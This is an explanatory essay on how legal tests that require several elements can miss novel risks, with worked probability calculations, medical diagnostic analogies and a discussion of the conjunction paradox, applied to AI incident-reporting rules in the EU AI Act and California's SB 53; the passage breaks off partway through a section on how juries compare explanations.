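# How legal tests with several required elements can miss new risks

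## What a test with several required elements is, and why it may miss new risks

Many legal rules apply only when several conditions are all met. To win a negligence suit, an injured person must show that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused the injury, and that the injury did real damage. Legislators in California and the European Union have written similar conditions into the rules on when an AI company must report a failure. Such a test excludes trivial cases, but it may also exclude serious ones, because meeting every condition can be unlikely even when each is likely to be met on its own. The test may be most likely to miss new risks, because there is little evidence about them yet.

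Suppose a statute requires a developer to report a failure if four conditions are met: the AI system caused the event, the event injured someone, the injury was serious, and the same fault could recur elsewhere. A hospital uses an AI system to rank incoming patients by urgency. One weekend the system ranks a stroke patient too low, and the patient loses the use of an arm. All four conditions are met, but on Monday nobody knows that. A nurse overrode some of the rankings that night, so the system probably caused the event, but the nurse may have. The stroke might have done the same damage even with prompt treatment. The arm may recover. The fault may lie in the hospital's own settings rather than in the model the developer sells to everyone. The developer's lawyer estimates that each condition is about 80% likely to be met. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four are met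 is about 41%. A lawyer who asks whether the whole test is probably met will therefore advise against reporting, while a colleague who considers each condition separately, and finds each more likely than not, will advise the developer to report.

### Elements, standards and burdens

Lawyers call each condition an *element*, or sometimes a "prong". Open Casebook's *Exercise*, a drill for law students, likens an element to the bar in a high jump. The elements are joined by "and", so a prosecutor who fails to clear one bar loses the case. A *conjunctive test* applies only if all its elements hold, while a *disjunctive test* applies if any one does.

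A statute's wording does not always make clear whether it requires every listed element or only one. In a separate opinion, a justice of the Texas Supreme Court complained that the Court had read "and" as "or", so that a provider could escape all consequences by listing one item where the statute required two. The justice compared this to a robot waiter that serves a ham and cheese sandwich as soon as either filling is in the bread.

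The *standard of proof* is how probable a fact must be before a decision-maker may treat it as shown. In most American civil cases the figure is anything above 50%. For criminal cases, where the standard is proof beyond a reasonable doubt, scholars often use 90% for the sake of argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives such thresholds from the costs of the two possible mistakes. A decision-maker should act on a claim that has probability *p* only if

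*p* / (1 − *p*) > (cost of acting wrongly) / (cost of wrongly failing to act)

If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a 90% probability of guilt. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. If overlooking a danger is nine times as bad as investigating it needlessly, the threshold for investigating is 10%. Some legal theorists don't accept that a standard of proof is a probability, and think a court should prefer the account that best explains the evidence.

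The *burden of proof* is one side's duty to show that the test is met, and that side loses if it fails to do so. Writers often use the same phrase for the standard of proof, as in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017). Lawyers also split the burden into a duty to produce evidence and a duty to persuade, which can fall on different sides (*Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, 2020). For example, a defendant who pleads self-defence may have to produce some evidence of it, after which the prosecution has to persuade the court that the defendant did not act in self-defence. The split matters for AI failures because the developer will usually hold most of the evidence, whichever side has to persuade the court.

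A *miss* is a real case that the test fails to catch, and a *false alarm* is a harmless case that it catches. The *detection rate* of an element, or of a whole test, is the share of real cases in which the decision-maker finds it met. Making a test stricter reduces false alarms but increases misses. Cranor points out in *Regulating Toxic Substances* (1993) that scientists who take great care never to call a harmless substance carcinogenic will let more carcinogens pass.

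It is hard to say how often each error occurs. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that various writers had called false alarms in health and environmental regulation, and judged only four of them genuine. About a third were real risks. In another third, the science was still unsettled, and people had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. This is good evidence that critics of regulation overstate false alarms, but much weaker evidence about the true ratio of false alarms to misses, because the 88 cases came from lists of complaints, and because a case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists had since become highly confident that the suspected danger was absent. That definition is itself a conjunctive test, and a *novel risk*, meaning a risk with little or no record of past harm, could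 hardly ever satisfy it.

### Tests inside tests

Real statutes combine requirements joined by "and" with alternatives joined by "or". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" with several others. The Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to any of four kinds of harm, one of which is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An infrastructure case therefore still needs an AI system, a causal link, the right kind of infrastructure, seriousness and irreversibility. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, also combines the two. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things, one of which requires both unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs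 into outputs) and a resulting death or injury (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Joining separate grounds for reporting with "or" helps less than one might expect if the decision-maker considers each ground separately. In *Aggregation and Law*, Porat and Posner (2012) describe a plaintiff with two independent claims, each 40% likely to be valid. The chance that at least one is valid is 64%, but the plaintiff loses both because American courts do not combine probabilities across claims. Courts do combine them within a single element. If a parked car rolls downhill into someone, the driver may have failed to set the brake, failed to turn the wheels to the kerb, or left the car out of gear, and a court can find the driver at fault without knowing which. A drafter who lists three ways of satisfying one element may therefore catch a case that three separate grounds would miss.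 Porat and Posner describe courts, though, and a company's compliance office may reason differently.

### Triggering a duty and releasing a product

The effect of requiring several elements depends on what happens when nobody can prove them. With a *trigger test*, someone has to show that all the elements hold before a duty, restriction or liability applies, and the activity continues until then. With a *release test*, someone has to show that all the elements hold before an activity may begin or a product may go on sale. Doubt about an element therefore allows risky activities to continue under a trigger test, but keeps activities from starting and products off the market under a release test. Each additional required element strengthens these effects.

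Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, made much the same distinction between two American agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, mostly sets standards for hazards already in use, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) screens new products. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA had to demonstrate a "significant risk" before it could tighten its limit on benzene; employers did not have to prove their workplaces safe. The FDA doesn't have to demonstrate such a risk to refuse a new food additive. Huber wrote that an agency like this can win in court "by proving its complete ignorance about the hazard involved". Often a regulator can't prove a product dangerous and its manufacturer can't prove it safe. Such a product stays on the market under a system like OSHA's and off it under one like the FDA's.

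Reporting duties differ from other trigger tests because the developer is usually the first to apply the test, and applies it to its own conduct. If the developer concludes that one element is missing, it files no report, and the regulator may never learn that the duty might have applied.

### Two ways to lose a real case

The hospital's stroke patient is an example of *compounding loss*, a miss that arises because each of several elements is uncertain. A *scope exclusion* is a miss that arises because one element plainly fails, however good the evidence. For example, if the system made the same mistake but a nurse spotted it and treated the patient in time, the developer would have nothing to report, because the statute requires an injury and there was none. This would be true even if the logs were complete and everyone agreed on what happened.

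A case that fails only because of uncertainty would pass if the evidence were perfect. Better evidence, a lower standard of proof, fewer elements or a shift in the burden of proof might each have saved it. If a case would fail even with perfect evidence, none of those changes would help unless they removed the element it fails. Otherwise, the drafter has to rewrite what that element covers, for instance by adding near misses to injuries. Rewriting the element would do little, however, for a developer who cannot tell whether the system or the nurse was at fault.

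Recent criticism of AI reporting rules mostly concerns scope exclusions, although its language can suggest otherwise. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) assessed ten documented incidents against eight criteria of their own and used the results to look for weaknesses in the EU AI Act and SB 53. They report "systematic under-detection". The causes they identify include rules that mostly require confirmed harm and rules that assess each incident alone. In their example of AI-made sexual deepfakes, a single image would rate as moderate harm, while the millions of images together would rate as severe. Better evidence about one image would not change that. They chose the ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so the exercise can find blind spots but cannot show how many real cases fall into them. Sidhu and colleagues reach a compatible result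 by comparing definitions. They find that most of those written for policy, including the EU's and the one the OECD uses, leave out events that nearly caused harm.

A case can also fall outside a test's scope because it narrowly misses a legal threshold. Porat and Posner imagine a seller whose misleading remarks fall just short of fraud and whose later breach of contract is not quite material. Even though the facts are not in doubt, the buyer cannot cancel the contract on either ground.

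Some cases fall between the two. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and use them to hurt someone in another country. The developer knows about the theft but cannot see the injury. The case would meet the test if the evidence were perfect, so it is not a scope exclusion. But only one element is in serious doubt, so doubt has not compounded across elements. Gomez and colleagues favour dropping the requirement of confirmed harm for a short list of such events, much as governments must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox.

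### The claim, and what it depends on

In its strongest form, the claim is that conjunctive trigger tests systematically undercount new risks, even when honest officials apply them and each element is sensible on its own. Adding a required element to a test can only exclude cases. For a familiar hazard, it excludes few real ones, because years of accidents and studies have settled most of the elements before anyone applies the test. A new risk lacks the history that would show how the harm comes about, how bad it gets and how often it happens. This leaves several elements in doubt at once, and the combined doubt defeats the case even though no single element looks weak enough to worry a drafter or a judge. A failed case may leave no trace in official records, so the next one can start with just as little evidence.

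Huber would question the contrast between old and new risks. He remarks that people who work in regulation find information lacking even for asbestos and wood fires. If he is right, the argument still applies to trigger tests that require several elements, but it gives less reason to think they miss new risks in particular.

Beyond that, the claim depends on how far the elements are independent, how the decision-maker combines them, and who bears the burden.

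Two elements are independent if learning that one holds leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Schwartz and Sober warn against confusing this with logical separateness. Rain and carrying an umbrella are logically separate, since either can happen without the other, but they tend to occur together if you follow accurate forecasts. They argue that most elements of a legal claim are linked in this way, so multiplying their separate probabilities exaggerates how much the probability of the whole claim falls, though each further uncertain element still lowers that probability. The hospital case supports their argument. If engineers trace the bad ranking to a flaw in the model itself, that finding settles most of the question of cause and makes it far more likely that the problem will recur elsewhere. This dependence is a difficulty for the strong form of the claim, because if one missing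 record leaves all the elements in doubt, a single discovery may resolve several of them.

Porat and Posner say it is uncertain how far courts judge elements separately or together. If two independent elements are each 60% likely, the plaintiff wins when the court judges them separately but loses when it judges them together, because the joint probability is 36%. Levmore, in *Conjunction and Aggregation* (2001), observes that statutes and courts could specify which method applies but do not. Philosophers of evidence call the tension between the two methods the conjunction paradox. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism (2026)* dismisses it, arguing that each element need only meet the standard individually, so nobody has any reason to work out the joint probability. If decision-makers behave that way, the stroke patient's case passes. Separate checking would still miss some real cases,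 because the evidence varies from one failure to the next. One report falls short on causation, another on seriousness, and either shortfall is enough to fail the test. A test can therefore miss many real cases even if each element has a respectable detection rate.

The burden of proof can reverse the claim. Huber found that Congress generally set standards for old hazards, such as cars and coal, and screened new ones, such as aircraft and nuclear plants, through advance licensing. Citing a long list of statutes, he concluded that American law was systematically harsher on new risks than on old ones, the opposite of the claim. But he was writing in 1983 about industries in which a new product needed a licence. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, but does not need anyone's approval to deploy it.

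## Calculating how many real cases a test will miss

Before a conjunctive test becomes law, its drafter can estimate what share of real cases it will miss. The arithmetic is easy. Finding honest numbers to put into it is much harder, especially for a new risk. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the elements, and count two of them separately only if each needs evidence of its own.
2. For each element, estimate the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless cases in which the decision-maker would find that element met.
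3. Judge whether the elements tend to fail in the same cases or in different ones.
4. Combine the rates.

The first step matters because lawyers can divide the same claim into more or fewer elements. A negligence claim may reach a jury as two elements, three or four, depending on how the judge groups duty, breach, causation and damage. Schwartz and Sober point out that regrouping requires no new evidence, so it can't make the claim less probable. A drafter who treated duty and breach as separate elements, each with an 80% chance of being proved, would overstate how many real cases the test misses, because proving breach already proves duty. But an element that requires a new fact can make the claim less probable. When the US Supreme Court held that a law against cross-burning must also require an intent to intimidate, prosecutors had to prove that intent as well.

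The calculation should start by subtracting incidents outside the statute's scope from the total number of dangerous incidents. If a tenth of those incidents are near misses and the statute requires an injury, the test can catch at most 90% of the total.

The second step is best done with a set of past cases that someone has since confirmed by other means. The drafter asks in how many of them the decision-maker would have found the element met on the evidence available at the time. Statisticians who design drug trials call the equivalent figure "power". Small sets give very rough answers. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a test for traces of blood in stool that detected 9 of 10 patients with bowel cancer. That is a detection rate of 90%, but with ten patients the 95% confidence interval runs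 from 56% to almost 100%. A legal test with four independent elements would catch under 10% of real cases if each element's rate were at the bottom of that range, and 99% if each were at the top.

A larger set of cases does not help if it leaves out the ones the test missed. Doctors often confirm a diagnosis only in patients who tested positive, so missed patients are not counted and the detection rate comes out too high. Even hospital records of who turned out to have cancer are incomplete. When Fanshawe and colleagues allowed for that, their estimate of the stool test's detection rate fell from 90% to 82%. A regulator that investigates only the incidents developers report has a worse version of the same problem.

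### The product rule

Take 1,000 real cases and a test with four elements, each with a detection rate of 80%. The decision-maker finds the first element met in 800 cases. If the second element is independent of the first, 80% of those 800 pass it too, which leaves 640. The third element leaves 512 and the fourth about 410. The test catches 41% of real cases and misses 59%. In general, for *k* independent elements with detection rates *d*₁ to *d*ₖ,

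detection rate of the whole test = *d*₁ × *d*₂ × … × *d*ₖ

False alarms follow the same rule. If each of the four elements wrongly appears to be met in 10% of harmless cases, all four will wrongly appear to be met in 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, of those cases.

A disjunctive test gives the mirror image. A real case now escapes only if the decision-maker misses all four elements, which happens in 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of cases, so the test catches 99.8%. But a harmless case has to clear all four elements to be left alone, and only 0.9⁴ = 66% manage that. The test wrongly catches the other 34%. (A rule requiring, say, three elements out of four would fall in between.)

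Suppose a regulator's field produces 10,000 incidents a year, of which 100 are real dangers. Under the conjunctive test, the regulator receives 42 reports, 41 of them real. Under the disjunctive test, it receives about 3,500, of which only one in 35 is real. An agency with a small staff would understandably want the conjunctive test. On these figures, the disjunctive test is better only if missing a real danger is at least 58 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing the theft of a model that could help someone build a weapon may well be that bad, but missing a spoiled hospital rota plainly isn't.

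The 0.01% figure is too low because it assumes that harmless cases look harmless in every respect, and the ones that reach a compliance office usually have something wrong with them. Suppose a patient was badly hurt, but the AI system had nothing to do with it. Two of the four elements are true, and the decision-maker finds each of them 80% of the time. The decision-maker also wrongly finds each of the other two 10% of the time. The test then wrongly flags 0.8² × 0.1² = 0.64% of such cases, which is 64 times the first estimate. A drafter should estimate false alarms from the harmless cases that most resemble real ones.

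### The same arithmetic in medicine

Medical researchers use these formulas routinely because many diagnoses depend on more than one test. They call the detection rate "sensitivity", and "specificity" is the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. The "believe the negative" rule requires every test to be positive, and the "believe the positive" rule requires only one.

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) applies both rules to Covid-19 tests. Three common rapid tests each detect roughly 70% of infections in people with symptoms. If the tests are independent, accepting any one positive result detects 97.5% of infections and gives false positives in 1.3% of healthy people. Requiring all three to be positive would detect 35% of infections.

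Doctors can run tests in parallel, all at once, or in series, where a patient takes the second test only if the first result doesn't settle the diagnosis. If all tests must be positive, the series ends at the first negative. Böttcher and colleagues show that the choice doesn't affect sensitivity or specificity, because the patient needs two positives either way. But some papers, such as *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of infected sheep, instead use "serial" for the rule that both tests must be positive and "parallel" for the rule that one positive is enough.

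Testing in series takes less work. If 1% of cases are real and the first element has the rates used above, only about 11% of cases need to be checked against the second. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tropical diseases, describes the usual arrangement as a sensitive test followed by a more specific and perhaps more expensive one for those who tested positive. Lawyers and compliance officers also work in series, since they don't need to assess how serious an injury is once causation has failed. The order of the elements doesn't affect how many real cases the whole test catches, but it changes what anyone learns about the cases that fail. If causation comes first, the file on a missed case may contain nothing about how serious the harm was.

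A survey in Norrbotten, in northern Sweden, shows the undercount in practice. In the spring of 2020 researchers tested 425 adults and counted someone as having had Covid-19 only if two different antibody tests were positive. They arrived at 1.9% of the population. Böttcher and colleagues corrected the figure with a standard formula:

true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

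The corrected share was 2.5%, so the survey had missed about a quarter of infections. The undercount had also raised the estimated death rate among infected people from 0.9% to 1.2%. The corrected share could be anywhere from 1.1% to 5%, and the correction assumes that the two antibody tests were independent, which the authors say may not be true. A regulator that knew its own detection rate could use the same formula to correct its annual count of incidents, but it still wouldn't know which incidents it had missed.

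### Why new risks lose more than their share

Suppose, for illustration, that each element is detected 90% of the time for a familiar risk and 60% of the time for a new one, because less evidence is available. The detection rate for the new risk is one-third lower on each element, and the relative gap widens with every element the drafter adds.

| Number of elements | Familiar risk caught | New risk caught | New as a share of familiar |
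|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 81% | 36% | 44% |
| 3 | 73% | 22% | 30% |
| 4 | 66% | 13% | 20% |
| 6 | 53% | 5% | 9% |

If *r* is the ratio between the two detection rates for one element (here 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds), the ratio for *k* independent elements is *r*ᵏ. With four elements, a one-third loss on each becomes a loss of about four-fifths overall. This arithmetic supports the claim that conjunctive tests undercount new risks in particular.

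The exponent should count only the elements that novelty affects. Whether a person was injured, for example, may be just as clear when the cause is new. If novelty lowers two of the four rates from 90% to 60%, the test catches 29% of new cases, rather than the 13% it catches when all four fall. A single element can also cause nearly all of the loss. If three elements stay at 90% and the fourth falls to 20%, the test catches 15%. That is almost as few as with four elements at 60%, but the drafter has only one element to repair.

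The standard blood testing for Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, is a conjunctive test that detects old infections well but misses many recent ones. Unless the patient has the characteristic rash, the usual North American diagnosis requires two positive blood tests, one after the other. According to Moore, Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Current Guidelines, Common Clinical Pitfalls, and Future Directions for Laboratory Diagnosis*, experts settled on this procedure in 1994 because no single test was good enough and adding the second cut false positives to under 2%. Waddell, Greig and colleagues (2016), in *The Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests for Lyme Disease in Humans*, pooled 13 studies of the procedure and found that it detected 46% of infections in the first month, 90% once the infection had begun to spread, and 99% in the late stage.

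The average over all stages is 58%, but that figure describes hardly any patient. *What is the real number of Lyme disease cases in Canada?* argues that critics use such averages to make the procedure look worse than it is. That objection is fair for late cases, but the average makes the procedure look better than it is for early ones. Similarly, a drafter who pools familiar and new incidents will overestimate how well a legal test works if most of the new ones are missing from the pool, so the two groups need separate estimates.

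The usual remedy for an early negative result is to test again after a month, but this doesn't always work. Waddell and colleagues found that detection stayed low in patients given antibiotics at the early stage, probably because the treatment ended the infection before much evidence of it had built up. Similarly, a developer who quickly fixes a fault may prevent anyone from proving how dangerous it was.

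### When elements fail together

Much of the failure to detect early Lyme disease comes from one cause that affects both required steps, rather than from misses compounding across them. Both blood tests look for antibodies, which the body takes weeks to produce, so a patient who has none yet will test negative on both. *Epidemiology, diagnosis and emerging therapies for Lyme disease of the Northern Hemisphere* therefore calls the weakness more a biological limit than a technical defect. Because the same missing input defeats both elements, removing either one would not have caught the case.

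The product rule has to change when elements depend on each other like this. For two elements A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is the detection rate for B among the real cases in which the decision-maker has already found A. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that a second test usually does better than average on patients whom the first test caught and worse than average on those it missed. This pattern helps under a conjunctive test, because only cases in the first group can still pass.

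Even a drafter who knows nothing about the dependence can put limits on its effect. In the example with 1,000 real cases, each element fails in 200. If all four elements fail in the same 200 cases, the test catches the remaining 800. If no two of them ever fail in the same case, the test loses 800 and catches 200. The true detection rate must therefore lie between 20% and 80%, and the 41% from the product rule is one point in that range. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds:

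max(0, *d*₁ + … + *d*ₖ − (*k* − 1)) ≤ detection rate of the whole test ≤ the smallest of *d*₁ to *d*ₖ

For the familiar risk in the table, with four elements at 90%, the test catches between 60% and 90% of real cases. For the new risk, it catches between 0% and 60%. At the top of both ranges, the share caught is one-third smaller for the new risk than for the familiar one, no matter how many elements there are. So dependence between the elements can shrink the penalty for novelty from *r*ᵏ to *r*, but can't remove it.

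We need data to know where real tests fall within the bounds. Böttcher and colleagues examined all 36 pairings of nine antibody tests for Covid-19 and found that, on average, both tests in a pair detected an infection 1.42 times as often as they would if they were independent. At that ratio, two tests that each detect 60% of infections would both detect the same infection 51% of the time, rather than 36%. The maximum is 60%, so most of the loss from requiring both tests disappears. But these were nine versions of one kind of test, and the elements of a statute are usually less alike.

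In Lyme disease testing, the share of cases missed depends heavily on the choice of the second step. Moore and colleagues report that one newer antibody test, used alone, detected 64% of early infections, compared with 48% for the standard pair. When researchers also required a positive result from an older test of the same general type, they still detected 61%, and false positives fell back to the level of the standard pair. Detection dropped so little because the two tests mostly failed on the same patients.

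Levin, Wormser and colleagues (2025) go further in *A novel single-tier serologic test to diagnose all stages of Lyme disease*, arguing that dropping the standard second step could double the detection of early cases. Their single test detected 94% of 50 early samples, while the standard two steps together detected 64%. Levin works for the company that developed the test. More importantly, 43 of the 50 samples came from patients who had already tested positive on the first standard step or both, so the comparison left out most of the people who have no antibodies yet. The result is decent evidence that the second step loses cases the first step catches, but little evidence of how many early infections any blood test could find.

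Dependence also means that requiring two positive results can protect healthy people much less than the product rule suggests. In the stool-test data of Fanshawe and colleagues, patients took the same test twice. Among 1,299 people without cancer, independence would predict about 11 with two positive results, but there were 63, because whatever caused the first false positive had often caused the second. Dependence also reduces the benefit of accepting either positive result. Independence would then predict a detection rate of 99%, but the actual rate stayed at 90%, because the one cancer patient whom the first test missed was also negative on the second. The 90% figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten cancer patients, but it illustrates why the 99.8% calculated earlier for a disjunctive test is a best guess only if the alternatives rest on different evidence.

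Meeting one element can also make another harder to meet. Böttcher and colleagues give the example of a swab test for the Covid-19 virus and a blood test for antibodies to it. Antibodies may take weeks to appear, and by then the virus has often gone, so a rule that required both tests to be positive would miss nearly everyone who had been infected. A statute that requires proof of both causation and irreversible harm could have the same problem. It may take a year to establish that a harm is irreversible, and the logs that would have shown the cause may no longer exist by then. In such a case, the product rule underestimates how many real cases the test will miss.

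When the dependence is unknown, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying low, moderate and high values to see how much the result changes. For two elements with the same detection rate *d* and correlation *ρ*, the chance of detecting both is *d*² + *ρd*(1 − *d*). With *d* at 80%, correlations of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give 64%, 68%, 72% and 76%.

### A worked example with missing records

When a test has more than two elements, it is often easier to think about the records behind them. In the hospital example, suppose the system's logs are the main evidence on causation and recurrence, and follow-up medical notes are the main evidence on the injury and its seriousness. Each record survives in 80% of real cases, independently of the other. The decision-maker finds each element met 95% of the time when its main record survives and 20% of the time when it doesn't.

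The detection rate for each element is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80%, as before. But the chance of finding both elements that share a record is 0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 73%, compared with 64% if they were independent. The test finds both pairs in 0.73² = 53% of real cases, compared with 41% under the simple product rule. If all four elements depended on one record, it would catch 65%.

Now suppose the risk is new, so nobody knew which records to keep, and each record survives in only half of the cases. The detection rate for a single element falls to 57.5%.

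| Records behind the four elements | Each survives in 80% of cases | Each survives in 50% of cases | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, one per element | 41% | 11% | 27% |
| Two, each shared by two elements | 53% | 22% | 42% |
| One, shared by all four | 65% | 41% | 63% |

With a single record, detection falls from 80 to 50, roughly in line with the survival of that record, but with four separate records it falls by almost three-quarters. The losses compound with the number of independent sources of evidence, so a drafter who counts only elements will often overestimate the effect. Shared records also make the problem easier to fix, since a duty to keep logs would help with both causation and recurrence.

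New AI risks probably involve both shared and separate gaps in evidence. Missing logs would make several elements harder to prove at once, but the gaps left by a lack of history need separate work to fill.

### One case and many cases

The developer's lawyer in the hospital example also calculated 41%, but that was the probability that all four conditions held in one particular case. The 41% from the product rule is the long-run share of real cases in which a decision-maker will find all four conditions met. People who argue about conjunctive tests often confuse the two, even though they can support opposite conclusions.

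In the first scenario, the evidence is always middling, with each of the four elements looking 80% likely in every incident. An official who asks whether each element is more likely than not will pass every incident. The official therefore misses no real cases, even though each incident has only a 41% chance of meeting the whole test.

In the second scenario, the official gets near-conclusive proof of any given element in 80% of real cases and no evidence of it in the rest. An incident that passes is almost certainly real, but the official misses 59% of the real ones. If the test adds a fifth element of the same kind, the probability for each incident in the first scenario drops to 33%, and the official still misses nothing. In the second scenario, the incidents that pass are about as certain as before, but the share of real cases caught drops to 33%.

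*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* argues that nobody needs the joint probability. That may be right for a judge deciding one case. But the paper also treats the choice of standard as a matter of policy, and a drafter making that choice has to know how many real cases each possible standard would miss.

Schwartz and Sober's point about dependence also mainly concerns the single case. They calculate that four independent elements must each be more than 84% probable before the whole claim is more likely than not, whereas if fault is 95% probable once causation is established, causation needs to be only about 53% probable. For detection, what matters is whether the proofs of the elements tend to occur together, because every element is true by definition in a real case that the wording covers. In their example of an armed robbery, the evidence of a threat is often also the evidence of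 a weapon. In the hospital example, engineers might prove a flaw in the model from one hospital's logs but need access to other hospitals to prove that it could recur. Because these proofs are separate even though the facts are closely linked, the product rule may be about right for the share of real cases caught while badly understating the probability in the single case.

The method of deciding matters as much as the evidence. If the official with the middling evidence asked whether the whole test was probably met, rather than whether each element was, every incident would have a 41% chance of meeting the test and would fail. The share of real cases caught would fall from 100% to zero.

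## Finding out how judges and juries combine the elements

Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether the law requires decision-makers to judge each element separately or the test as a whole. There is much less research on what people actually do, but it suggests that most people do neither.

### The conjunction paradox

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen started the debate about the conjunction paradox with *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). In the usual example, which Schwartz and Sober also use, a plaintiff has to prove carelessness, causation and damage, and the evidence makes each 60% likely. The plaintiff wins if the jury considers the elements one at a time, but loses if it considers the claim as a whole, because the probability of all three is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% if they are independent. The paradox is that American law seems to endorse both methods.

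Suppose a court hears 1,000 such cases and the probabilities are accurate, so 216 of the claims are valid. If the court judges each element separately, all 1,000 plaintiffs win, 784 of them wrongly. If it judges the whole claim, they all lose, including the 216 who should have won. Judging by element therefore catches every valid claim in the group but overcounts them, with about 3.6 false alarms for each.

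Under this method, each additional element also lowers the overall probability at which a claim can pass. If two independent elements are each just over 50% likely, the whole claim may be only 25% likely, and with four such elements it may be 6% likely.

That looks absurd as a way to decide who pays damages, where wrongly making a defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly denying a plaintiff compensation. It looks more reasonable for a duty to report. If overlooking a real danger is at least 3.6 times as bad as filing a needless report, a developer should report a case that is 21.6% likely to meet the test. Judging each element separately can therefore give a safety rule roughly the low threshold it needs, but only by accident, because the threshold depends on how many elements the drafter listed.

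Cohen concluded that ordinary probability does not apply to trials and proposed a different kind, which few evidence scholars adopted. Later writers have offered less drastic answers.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Dale Nance, an American evidence scholar, pointed out in 1986 that the paradox depends on an unnecessary assumption, that a plaintiff who proves each element *must* win. If proving each element is necessary but not sufficient, the jury can then ask whether the whole claim is probable, and the two rules no longer conflict. Schwartz and Sober develop this answer, arguing that the list of elements gives the jury a quick way to reject a claim. A claim can't be more probable than any of its elements, so if one element falls below 50%, the claim does too, and the jury doesn't need to multiply probabilities.

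They add that the two rules disagree less often than multiplication suggests, because elements are usually linked. Courts exclude irrelevant evidence, and one fact is relevant to another only if it changes the other's probability. The facts in a well-prepared case therefore support each other almost by definition. A shaky eyewitness might be only 50% likely to be right alone, but almost certain to be right once strong circumstantial evidence points to the same person. The exceptions they find are mostly questions of status, such as whether someone caught with a gun has a previous conviction, and these are usually easy to prove.

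This is the most logically convincing answer, but it resolves the paradox by choosing the stricter rule. Schwartz and Sober accept that some plaintiffs will prove every element and still lose. They regard the feeling that this is unfair as a mathematical mistake, and they are right if the aim is to reject claims that are more likely false than true. But a safety regulator may consider overlooking a danger much worse than investigating needlessly. In that case, a drafter who adopts the stricter rule also needs to set the threshold for the whole test well below 50%, or the test will still undercount risks.

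Jury instructions determine whether American law already follows the stricter rule. Schwartz and Sober read the model instructions of 55 jurisdictions (states, the District of Columbia and federal circuits), 47 sets for civil cases and 45 for criminal ones. In 11 of the civil sets and 15 of the criminal ones, they found wording that requires a verdict for the plaintiff or prosecutor once each element is proved. Under Virginia's criminal instructions, for example, jurors who find each element proved beyond a reasonable doubt "shall find the defendant guilty". The other 66 sets leave jurors room to reject a claim even when each element is proved, though few do so explicitly.

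The count depends on taking "each" and "every" to mean one at a time and "all" to mean together, as Schwartz and Sober did, though they admit that ordinary usage is looser. Verdict forms can also separate the elements. On California's form for negligence, jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent, then whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm, and then what the damages are. A juror who answers yes twice has no obvious place to record that the whole story is improbable. So the survey is good evidence that the law is divided, but it can't show how jurors decide.

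### The weakest element

Clermont (2018), in *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*, denies that there is any paradox. On this view, a jury forms a degree of belief from the evidence rather than estimating the odds that a fact is true, because nobody will ever find out for certain. Degrees of belief combine differently from odds, and a claim is as believable as its least believable element. If a jury believes one element to degree 0.7 and another to 0.6, it believes the claim to 0.6, so a plaintiff who proves each element has proved the claim.

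Clermont also changes what it means to prove a single element. The jury starts with no belief either way. As evidence comes in, it forms some belief that the fact is true and some that it is false, and leaves the rest uncommitted. In Clermont's example, belief in the fact reaches 0.4, belief in its opposite reaches 0.2, and 0.4 stays uncommitted. The fact is proved because the civil standard requires only that belief in it be stronger than belief in its opposite.

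This part of the theory matters a great deal for novel risks because, when evidence is thin, most belief stays uncommitted. An element could then pass with a belief of only 0.10 that it is true, against 0.05 that it is false. If regulators reasoned this way, a lack of evidence would not count against recognising a new hazard, as long as the little evidence they had pointed towards danger.

The rule about the weakest link is harder to accept. Clermont gives the example of a man who is 60% likely to be the person responsible for an accident, where whoever was responsible was 70% at fault. Clermont concludes that the man is 60% likely to be liable. Schwartz and Sober reply that this works only because Clermont treats 70% fault as complete fault. If 70% is rounded up to 100%, ordinary multiplication also gives 60%.

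The rounding makes sense for matters of degree, because once an injury is bad enough to count as serious, no doubt remains to carry forward. It makes much less sense for a question such as whether a fault lies in the developer's model or in the hospital's settings. If causation and recurrence each turn out to be real in 60% of incidents, independently, both will be real in 36%, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Clermont would answer that courts never learn the truth, so they can't use such a figure. But a safety regulator sometimes does learn it, for instance when engineers later reproduce a fault.

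### The better story

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, also scholars of evidence, think that juries compare explanations. The plaintiff wins by offering the better explanation of the evidence as a whole, as long as it includes every element. In one of their examples, the plaintiff wins with an account that is only 40% likely, and so probably false, because the defendant's two alternatives are each 10% likely.

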